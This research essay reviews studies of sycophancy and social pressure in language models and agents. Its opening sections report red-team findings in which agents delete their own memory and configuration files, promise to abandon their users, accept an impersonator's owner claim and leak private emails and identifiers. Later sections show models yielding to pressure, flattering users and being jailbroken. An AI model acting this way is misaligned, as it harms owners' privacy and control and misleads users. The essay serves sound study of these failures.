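Language models increasingly run as agents that can use tools, so giving in to a user can have consequences beyond a bad answer. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents could run commands and edit the files that held their memory and instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

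One agent, Ash, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected in a public channel, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer as not enough, and Ash kept offering more. It showed the researcher the full document and deleted names, email addresses and descriptions of people's research from its memory files. It eventually agreed to leave the server and announced that it would stop responding to anyone.

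Ash refused some requests. It would not show its complete memory file, though it provided a record of what it had removed. It offered to delete the whole file, then withdrew the offer, and still refused to delete it when the researcher made forgiveness depend on the deletion. Some of its concessions also had little effect. Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. It never left the server, because after more than an hour its owner told it that it could stay, and it agreed immediately.

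In another case, a different researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach and added time pressure. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated ones.

Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and did not try to estimate how often they occur. One case is enough to show that an agent with real tools can delete its own records and promise to abandon its users because someone other than its owner blames it for something.

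The case doesn't show that blame was necessary. Nobody made the same demands of Ash in a neutral tone. Two other agents in the study, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, carried out most requests from people other than their owner without any emotional pressure. Some of the demands were also reasonable, because a person whose details an agent has published without permission has good grounds to ask it to delete them.

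Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the behaviour by rewarding helpfulness and responsiveness to distress, but they did not test this. They also observe that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. That tendency fits the end of the episode well. Ash reversed itself as soon as the owner stepped in, whereas someone who badly wanted the researcher's forgiveness would probably have hesitated. The owner's approval may also have counted for more than the researcher's.

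### Roles assigned to the model

The word "persona" covers two techniques. The user or developer may give the model a role to play, which is an instruction the model can follow. The user may also claim to be someone in particular, which is a factual claim that may or may not be true.

Assigned roles have a large effect on answers. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the sycophancy index was 0.35 for the balanced character, between 0.87 and 0.94 for the three sycophantic ones, and 0.05 for the character that put accuracy first. The sycophantic characters almost never corrected anyone. The type of pressure in the scene mattered less than the character's description, and the sycophantic characters' scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.99 as the pressure changed.

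This is not very surprising, because the descriptions included instructions to give way. The results show that Gemma can play a sycophant convincingly and that a few sentences can make it much less sycophantic. They don't show how sycophantic it is without an assigned role, since even the balanced character was an assigned role.

The unity messages in the Wharton study come closest to a test of how roles affect refusals. But the published example combines an assigned character with a claimed family tie, so the gain in compliance can't be attributed to the role alone.

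Roles can also be unstable. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* that after a developer had assigned personality traits to several models, users' messages alone could largely reverse the traits the models reported on questionnaires. These questionnaires measure how a model describes itself, so a model that reports being more or less agreeable won't necessarily grant more or fewer requests.

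### Identities claimed by the user

A model can reasonably change its answer when a user claims an identity. A pharmacist and a worried parent may need different answers to the same question about a medicine. Huang and colleagues cite work by Maltbie and Raval suggesting that a user's perceived attributes also affect how readily models agree. That effect is harder to justify when the facts are the same.

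An agent often has to decide whether someone is its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash by copying the owner's Discord display name, then asked for privileged actions. Ash refused in their existing channel because the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the claim. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

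The same agent, running the same model, responded differently to the same false claim, and the main difference was the information it had. Flattery and guilt played no obvious part. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on platforms without a reliable ID.

A researcher also succeeded with a less ambitious claim, telling another agent, Jarvis, that he was working with its owner and had a deadline. Jarvis listed the owner's emails and then revealed their contents, including a bank account number. It is unclear how much the claim helped, since other agents in the study complied with similar requests from strangers. The wording of the request clearly mattered, though. Jarvis refused a direct request for the owner's social security number but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it.

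A researcher posing as their owner emailed the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents called this social engineering and refused to cooperate. To check, they messaged the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said had been stolen, and accepted the reply as proof. They were right, but if the story had been true, they would have trusted the impostor and turned away their real owner.

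## Does a model yield to win approval, or because it takes the user's word as evidence?

A model that changes a correct answer after a user objects may be placating the user or treating the objection as evidence that it made a mistake. The two are hard to tell apart because an objection usually expresses both displeasure and disagreement. Social psychologists had the same problem with people in the 1950s, and their approach to it is still useful.

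### Two reasons to go along with a group

In Solomon Asch's experiments, each participant picked which of three lines matched a fourth. People judging alone averaged well under one error each. In the group sessions, everyone else in the room was working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Some participants then repeated it.

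In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons people yield to others. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. Informational influence leads someone to accept what others report "as evidence about reality". For example, if a measuring instrument that had always been right contradicted your judgement of two lines, you might well change your mind because you trusted the reading, with no wish to please the instrument.

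Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students. They kept the false answers the same and varied what the students stood to lose socially. The table shows the average number of errors that matched the group's false answers, over two series of 18 judgements.

| Situation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, answering with a button | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, as a team competing for theatre tickets | 12.47 |
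| Face to face, after writing down and signing one's own answer | 2.52 |

Even behind partitions, students made far more errors than people do alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence. Some normative influence probably remained, because many students didn't realise their answers were anonymous. Belonging to a team doubled the errors, although the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen team members mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, but no student outside a team did.

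### Pressure and evidence

A changed answer is not irrational in itself. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to judge how far new information should move a model. For an objection, the rule is

odds of being right after the objection = odds before × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

Suppose users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. A model that was 80% sure of its answer starts with odds of 4 to 1. The objection cuts them to 4 to 3, or 57%, so the model should keep its answer. A model that was 70% sure falls to 44%, and if there are only two possible answers, it should switch. Whether the objection justifies a change therefore depends on how sure the model was beforehand, and approval plays no part in the calculation.

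In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) propose two formal tests, which they also use to design a training method. They write π(· | P, C, Q) for the probabilities a model gives its possible replies to question Q, given evidence C in the prompt and social pressure P. C′ is evidence for the opposite answer, and ∅ means no pressure.

- Pressure independence: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q) at every level of pressure. Adding pressure alone changes nothing.
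- Evidence responsiveness: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q), with or without pressure. Swapping the evidence changes the answer.

In practice, Mohsin and colleagues measure how far apart two replies are in meaning, and allow for small differences.

Suppose a model is asked, "Is the museum open on Mondays?" The evidence C is a notice that the museum is closed on Mondays, and C′ is a notice that it is open every day. The pressure comes from a user who insists that it is open on Mondays. Three imaginary models might answer as follows.

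| Model | C, no pressure | C, with pressure | C′, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the notice | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Never changes its answer | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Gives way to the user | Closed | Open | Open |

Only the model that reads the notice passes both tests. The stubborn model passes the first but fails the second, because it would send people away from an open museum. The compliant model fails the first, and it fails the second because the notice makes no difference to its answer once the user insists.

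These tests depend on where one draws the line between pressure and evidence. Mohsin and colleagues count a pharmacological argument as evidence and a doctor's demand for agreement as pressure. But they also count a plain "As an expert, I believe..." as pressure, although an expert's opinion is some evidence even without an argument. Similarly, the user who insists that the museum is open may have seen it open last Monday. A model that applied Bayes' rule to such remarks would fail the test of pressure independence even if it didn't care about approval.

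Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, have the same difficulty. They add a short remark for or against a position to otherwise identical prompts, and score a model by the base-10 logarithm of

P(model takes the position | remark in favour) / P(model takes the position | remark against)

Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 on moral disputes from Reddit, meaning it was roughly three times as likely to blame the poster when the remark did. Scores generally rose as the remarks became more certain. Bhalla and Gligorić regard certainty without new content as social pressure, but a model that treated the remarks only as evidence would show the same pattern, because people who are certain are probably right more often than people who are guessing.

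### A bare assertion works best

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of pressing a wrong answer on five models that reason about images. The questions involved clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and the researchers kept only those a model had answered correctly without pressure. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over all five. In the first column the pressure came with the question, and in the second it came after the model had answered.

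| Form of pressure | With the question | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Social consensus | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| The user's belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| The user's firm conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

A flat statement was more than twice as effective as a firmly expressed conviction at getting the model to yield. This is hard to explain if the model yields simply to win approval. A model trying to please people should yield most to the users who are most invested in the answer, since contradicting a firm conviction is more likely to offend than correcting a flat statement.

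One explanation is that "I believe" marks a claim as an opinion, which a reader can discount, while a bare statement looks like a given fact of the problem. This fits the idea that models treat the prompt as information, but it doesn't mean they weigh that information sensibly. If they did, a claim attributed to an authority should sway them more than the same claim alone.

When Islam and colleagues reworded the messages, the bare statement still ranked first and authority second, but they could no longer distinguish the rate for conviction from the rates for belief or consensus. So the low rate for conviction may partly reflect how the original message was worded.

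On average, appeals to authority swayed the models more than appeals to consensus before they had answered, but consensus swayed them more afterward. Islam and colleagues call the later pressure repeated, although each conversation contained only one objection. The reversal comes from just two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less responsive to authority and much more responsive to consensus after answering, while Grok 4.2 became far more resistant to both, especially authority, whose effect fell from 39.3% to 1.0%. If each cue worked by promising a fixed amount of approval, their order shouldn't depend on whether the model had already answered. The reversal doesn't follow from weighing evidence either, so it mainly counts against any explanation with a single motive.

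The models' written reasoning is more informative. A model that agreed only to please the user could work out the right answer in its reasoning and then give a different one. The models rarely did this, and their reasoning nearly always went wrong along with their answer. In a further test on the hardest cases, Islam and colleagues restored the model's own earlier reasoning while keeping the user's pressure in place. On the maths problems, this made 79.2% of the answers correct again. It should have made little difference if the models had been changing only their final answer to please the user. On the pathology images, it recovered only 31.4%, so something other than the reasoning was keeping most of those answers wrong.

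### Who makes the claim

If models treat claims as evidence, they should also follow claims that don't come from the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

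The models that resisted users also resisted credible sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5's apparent independence from the user may therefore be partly a general reluctance to change its answers.

An unsupported claim still worked better coming from the user than from a neutral third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar result for seven models, which yielded more often to an opinion stated in the first person than to the same opinion attributed to someone else. The gap averaged 13.6% and appeared at every stated level of expertise. This is some evidence that models yield to win approval, since users presumably care more about their own opinions than about other people's. But the models may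 also have taken the first-person opinion as stronger evidence, because it is direct testimony rather than hearsay.

### Uncertainty and hard questions

People who aren't sure of an answer have good reason to listen to others. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each and measured how much the answers varied:

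H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. H is 0 if every attempt gives the same answer, and 1 if the attempts split evenly between two answers. The researchers then offered the model a new, wrong option and counted how often it switched. Across four subjects, average switching rates were between 10% and 29% for questions with H = 0, and between 30% and 40% for the rest. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when H was 0 and 77.2% of the time otherwise.

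Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 pure sycophancy and compare it to normative influence. They compare the additional switching under uncertainty to informational influence, which is reasonable, but the comparison to normative influence is doubtful. In their main experiment, the follow-up message only asked the model to consider another option and make a final choice. Nobody said the option was right or showed annoyance, so there was little approval to win. A model may take a request to reconsider as a hint that its answer was wrong. Even a model that gives the same answer 100 times could be consistently mistaken.

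In people too, yielding more when uncertain doesn't show whether the cause is a wish for approval or trust in others' answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that uncertainty would make people more susceptible to both influences, because someone with little confidence in an answer has less reason to defend it. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found tentative signs that uncertainty has a similar effect on language models. When a model's private information and the group's information cancelled out exactly, models favoured the group's information only in the more uncertain task.

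Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied how hard it was to check the user's claim. They wrote pairs of questions about the same logic puzzle. Refuting the wrong answer took one clue for the easy question in each pair and 4 to 16 clues for the hard one. The user then pushed the wrong answer three times. Eight models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, ended up adopting it in 6.4% of conversations about the easy questions and 29.7% of those about the hard ones. For simple facts, the rate was 1.3%.

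Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle anyway. Yang and colleagues counted a question as solvable for a model if, before any pressure, it answered correctly in at least 80% of the other conversations about that question. On hard puzzles, models gave up 3.5% of the answers they could reliably find, but followed the user in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve. Two of the models were also run with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted any wrong answers on the puzzles or on a set of linear equations. The user's mood and persistence were the same, so a desire for approval can explain the earlier concessions only if it disappears when a model reasons longer.

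Emotional framing didn't help the user. Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of all conversations, and repetition with an emotional opening in 13.2%.

Results were very different for personal choices, which the models endorsed in 77.0% of conversations. Yang and colleagues liken this to normative influence. But a person's wishes are a legitimate reason for many personal decisions, and users usually know more about their own lives than the model does. Claude Sonnet 5's endorsements also fell from 85% to 30% when the user's mood changed from joy to despair, which fits poorly with a wish to please. The model may have become more cautious because the choice now looked risky.

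### Being kind without giving way

Some measures of sycophancy count warm language as well as changed answers. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) that this confuses deference with receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view even if you reject it. Suppose a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. A receptive model can say that it understands the poem's appeal but sees serious flaws. A deferential model says that it likes the poem too, and may do so curtly.

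Isley and colleagues tested the measures on replies to people who had described a personal conflict and were in the wrong, according to the top-ranked comment. Replies that scored higher on social sycophancy also tended to be more receptive (r = 0.64). The researchers then had a model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive while still telling the person they were wrong. The rewrites kept that verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored clearly higher on sycophancy.

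In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. So a model could win much approval through its tone while keeping its answer, and a sycophancy score that counts tone can't show whether the model changed its answer.

### Which experiments can isolate approval?

To isolate the effect of approval, an experiment needs a cue that changes how the user will feel about the answer without changing what the user is likely to know. Claims of expertise, certainty or consensus don't meet this condition, and neither does an ordinary objection. Two experiments come much closer, but their results differ.

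Shapira, Cheng and Orgad kept the user's wrong claim the same and varied whether the reply would be seen by the user, who could respond, or only by an independent grader. The claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers and could act on that information.

This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing to please that particular user. It doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing, which could continue when there is nobody to please. The researchers also told the models in both versions that only factual correctness would count towards their score, which may have suppressed an effect that appears in ordinary conversations.

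Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer. Each model took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who were voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a preference and told it that some colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models went along with their colleagues more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. Five did so more often when the prompt said the vote would affect later evaluations than when it said the vote would not. The colleagues were equally well informed in every version, so informational influence can't easily explain the differences.

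These models were therefore sensitive to approval in the behavioural sense. That doesn't show they wanted approval, because people vote more cautiously when colleagues are watching, and a model imitating a person in a meeting would do the same.

The two results are compatible if social cues matter mainly when nothing else settles the answer. The instruction about correctness or the choice of models could also explain the difference. A better experiment would use factual questions without that instruction and independently vary whether the suggested answer comes from a reliable source or a random draw, and whether the user hopes it is right or doesn't care. A user's hope is not evidence that a randomly drawn answer is correct, so a model that adopted such answers more often when the user hoped they were right would be responding to the user's feelings.

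## Where does a model's sensitivity to approval come from?

A model can pick up sensitivity to approval at two points in its training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text full of people who defer to experts, return favours and back down in arguments. In post-training, human raters compare the model's replies and may prefer those that agree with the user. Recent experiments suggest that models learn to lean towards a claim in the prompt from pretraining text, while their readiness to drop an answer they have already given comes mostly from post-training.

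### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued early on, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that raters are partly responsible for sycophancy. They found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing data comparing pairs of replies, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one. A rater who can't check the facts may choose the sycophantic reply because it seems more convincing, even if they don't enjoy agreement.

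Even a slight preference among raters can change a model's behaviour a lot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rating-based training that most assistants go through. For example, raters might choose a reply that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time.

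1. The reward model learns the preference. A common type of reward model assumes that reply A beats reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score it gives each reply. To reproduce a win rate of 55%, it has to score the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.
2. Reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards high scores. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). The number β measures how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to the original model.
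3. The odds of agreeing therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.2β). With β = 10, they become about 7.4 times as high.

The table shows what this does to two imaginary models, one that often agreed with false beliefs before this training and one that rarely did.

| Strength of training (β) | Model that agreed 20% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% |
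| 10 | 65% | 7% |

The raters' preference is the same in both columns, but the first model changes much more. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out, a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs gives this kind of training little to amplify. So the two sources of sycophancy can combine. Earlier training determines the model's initial rate of agreement, and the ratings then multiply the odds that it agrees.

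The example simplifies by giving every agreeing reply the same score. When scores vary, strong training can make the model agree more often because a few agreeing replies score very high, even if corrections score higher on average.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. If replies that agree with the user always score even slightly higher than the others, the chosen reply will agree whenever at least one of the draws does. With ten draws, a model that agrees 20% of the time would then agree 89% of the time.

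In computational experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that the higher scores shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

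The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

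The checks before release partly shared the weakness of the training. The evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release didn't test for sycophancy, and their results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. If people's ratings favour agreeable replies, a trial that relies on those ratings will also favour more agreeable models.

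The case fits the mechanism above, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version of the update without the thumbs-up signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed.

### Which behaviour is there before post-training?

Testing the same model at successive stages of its training can show when sycophancy appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and one or more post-trained versions of it. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence claiming that a particular option was right.

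A model changes its answer only if the claim's influence outweighs its initial confidence. To separate the two, the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model and calculated

lead = ln p(model's own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The suggested answer can replace the model's original answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. A push of 2 would change the model's answer. If the probabilities were 96% and 1%, a lead of 4.6, the same push would not change it, even though the claim influenced the model just as much.

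This distinction matters because post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying their typical lead by about 2 to 20. When a question included a claim, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though the claims pushed them no less. Counting changed answers would therefore make the post-trained models look less sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first, deference to a claim in the prompt, was already present in every base model. For example, a professor's statement moved base models more than a statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. Across ten pairs of claims in each lineage and dataset, the stronger claim was the same for the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

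Much of this deference comes from an answer simply being mentioned, which makes the model more likely to choose it. Naming an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. The differences between sources were small in base models. Post-training widened them considerably in three of the lineages, giving more weight to professors and users.

The push is about the size one would expect from a model that treats claims as evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the same evidence should change the lead by a fixed amount. Within each model, the push differed by no more than a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, even though the lead was several times larger for firmly held ones. But the models didn't weigh the evidence very well. A claim by someone who is nearly always wrong still made the suggested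 option more likely, when it should have made it less likely.

### Dropping an answer when the user objects

Yao and colleagues tested the second kind of sycophancy in conversation, by having the user doubt the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative. They could measure this in only three base models, because a fourth stopped replying with a letter. The three models mostly kept their answers, and changed almost none of the ones they held most firmly.

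Every post-trained model gave up some correct answers. The released versions gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly. When the user's reply named a different answer, post-trained models adopted it for 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came with the question instead, it changed only 12% to 52% of those answers.

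Most of the models gave up even confident answers when the user named an alternative. All the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up every one of their most confident answers. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should have kept more of those than of its guesses, so Yao and colleagues describe the behaviour as compliance. The released Qwen2.5 model was an exception, giving up nearly all its low-confidence answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones.

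The habit of giving way when a user expresses doubt begins before training on raters' comparisons. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version trained only on demonstrations gave way most often, and preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every training stage. If the assistant in the demonstrations often apologises and reconsiders when a user objects, the model will learn to do the same. Raters may still have influenced the model indirectly, since another assistant trained on ratings may have written some of the demonstrations.

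The contrast with base models has exceptions. The Llama 3.1 base model adopted a named alternative about half the time, however firmly it had held its own answer. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which other small base models dropped about half their answers after a simple challenge. A base model may also keep an answer for reasons other than resisting pressure, such as a tendency to repeat text already in the transcript. All these results come from very short conversations in which models gave single-letter answers without reasoning first.

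The two kinds of sycophancy help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions in the prompt, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Researchers who tested whether assistants back down in conversation were more likely to blame post-training. According to Yao and colleagues, each group was right about the behaviour it measured.

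### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train models to sound friendly, which can make them agree with users more even when nobody rates the replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on the warmer replies.

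The researchers compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made.

| User's message | Additional errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 6.8 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

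Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap, because the warm models also made more errors when there was no belief to agree with. The false belief added about 4 points to the gap, and the emotion added about 1 more.

Sadness had a larger effect than the other emotions, widening the gap from 7.4 points with no personal cue to 11.9. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, so warmth training didn't seem to make the models especially easy to flatter.

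As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain the warm models' errors.

However, the warm replies may have taught the models more than a tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to reassure users and validate their feelings as well as sound friendly. A model trained on such replies could learn to validate users' beliefs too.

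No one rewarded the models for winning approval in this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the link between warmth and error. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so models may learn from text that warm speakers avoid contradicting people. Or raters may have preferred warmth to correctness during the models' earlier post-training. All five models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Giving base models the same warmth training would help, because no rater has yet influenced them directly.

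### Does warmth also weaken refusals?

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, did find a link between emotional training data and jailbreaks, though the evidence is mixed. They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on different sets of conversations, with 1,431 examples in each. They sent each model 300 harmful requests and counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained none of about 30 refusal phrases. The table shows the jailbreak rates for three of the sets.

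| Model | Before fine-tuning | Empathetic dialogues | Emotional-support conversations | Disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 84.7% | 51.3% |

The empathetic dialogues raised the jailbreak rate by 22 to 35 percentage points on three of the four models. The rate on the fourth, Llama, was already 94%, so it had little room to rise. Conversations with disagreeable users, who tend to be sceptical, direct and hard to pressure, lowered the rate on all four.

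Cheung and Yang also tried 265 other prompts, most of which used attack techniques such as persuasion and role-play. The empathetic dialogues again made three models refuse less often, while Llama stayed at 97%. The published rates combine all the techniques, so they don't show whether these models became more vulnerable to social cues in particular.

It's also unclear whether warmth caused the rise. Cheung and Yang cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals. The experiment had no emotionally neutral conversations for comparison, so it can't show that warmth was the cause. The emotional-support conversations raised the rate on two models and lowered it on two, so emotional content doesn't always have the same effect.

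The scoring is another problem. A model trained on sympathetic small talk might answer a harmful request with a worried question, which the phrase detector would count as a jailbreak. The detector could also miss a real jailbreak if the reply begins with an apology and then helps.

The results for disagreeable users also have weaknesses. Cheung and Yang chose disagreeableness from ten candidate traits in a pilot on Llama, with the test they later used to measure success. Llama then showed by far the largest improvement, which may partly reflect that choice. On Qwen and SmolLM3, which played no part in the pilot, the rate fell by only 4 and 2 points, too little to rule out chance with 300 requests. The 16-point fall on Mistral is more convincing.

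A second experiment followed the procedure of Ibrahim and colleagues more closely, using warm rewrites of real ChatGPT conversations, and raised jailbreak rates on only two of the four models. Differences in training could explain why Ibrahim and colleagues saw no change in refusals. Their learning rate for open models, which controls how much each training step changes a model, was one-twentieth of Cheung and Yang's. They also tested mostly larger models and had a language model judge the replies.

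Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* that models scoring higher on extraversion, intuition and feeling in a Myers-Briggs questionnaire were easier to jailbreak.

### Does being trained on approval make a model want it?

Training on people's ratings can make a model more agreeable without making it want approval. The training calculation is the same whether or not the model anticipates approval, and a reward used in training need not become one of the model's goals.

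A model's training history doesn't rule out that it has a goal of winning approval. A model that pursued approval would often agree with its raters and get high scores, which would reinforce its behaviour, but a model with only a habit of agreeing could write the same replies and get the same scores.

The training stage at which a behaviour appears offers a little more information about its source. Imitation is the simplest explanation for models that drop their answers after training on demonstrations alone, because they learned by copying replies and were not directly rewarded for approval. The same explanation fits the warm models in the *Nature* study, which also became more sycophantic by copying. A trained disposition seems more likely for the GPT-4o update, which increased the weight of users' ratings. Neither explanation requires an approval drive, although reinforcement learning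 could still produce one in a model that began by imitating.

To tell whether a model agrees out of habit or because it pursues approval, researchers would have to test it in situations where agreeing no longer wins approval. If a user plainly dislikes being agreed with, a model that agrees out of habit may keep agreeing, while one that pursues approval should try something else.

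## What would separate a real approval or belonging drive from imitation?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that its last answer was brilliant, then asks it for a job reference that exaggerates her role in a project. The assistant writes the reference, but declines the same request when she leaves out the praise. Imitation, a trained disposition and a drive would each explain this differently.

An imitating assistant agrees to a request that comes with a compliment because agreement often follows compliments in the text it learned from. Whether it agrees depends on the character it is playing. If instructed to play an editor who distrusts flattery, the same model might refuse because such an editor would.

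A trained disposition to please users depends on the model's history. Raters may have given higher scores to replies that thanked the user for a compliment and then did what she asked, and training would then have strengthened whatever computations produced those replies. The raters' approval explains why the habit exists, but the model isn't pursuing approval, so it might keep agreeing with a user who has just said she despises yes-men.

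A model with an approval drive is trying to get the user's good opinion. The compliment shows that her approval is available, and writing the reference is a way to keep it. The model agrees only to please her, so if what pleases her changes, its reply should change too. If she said she admires assistants who stand up to her, the model should refuse to write the reference.

The goal of a belonging drive is lasting acceptance by a person or group, whereas a stranger can give approval in a single message. Praise would matter to a model with this drive mainly as a sign that it was still welcome, so calling it part of the team should influence it more than calling its answer brilliant. A threat to exclude it should also influence it, even from someone who had never praised it.

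These explanations can combine. A model may imitate a character who craves approval, and while it plays that character, it will do much of what a model with a drive would do. Training can also turn one character's manner into a habit that appears in every conversation. None of the three explanations implies that the model feels anything, because whether a system has a drive depends on how it behaves and what produces the behaviour.

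### Does the wish belong to a character?

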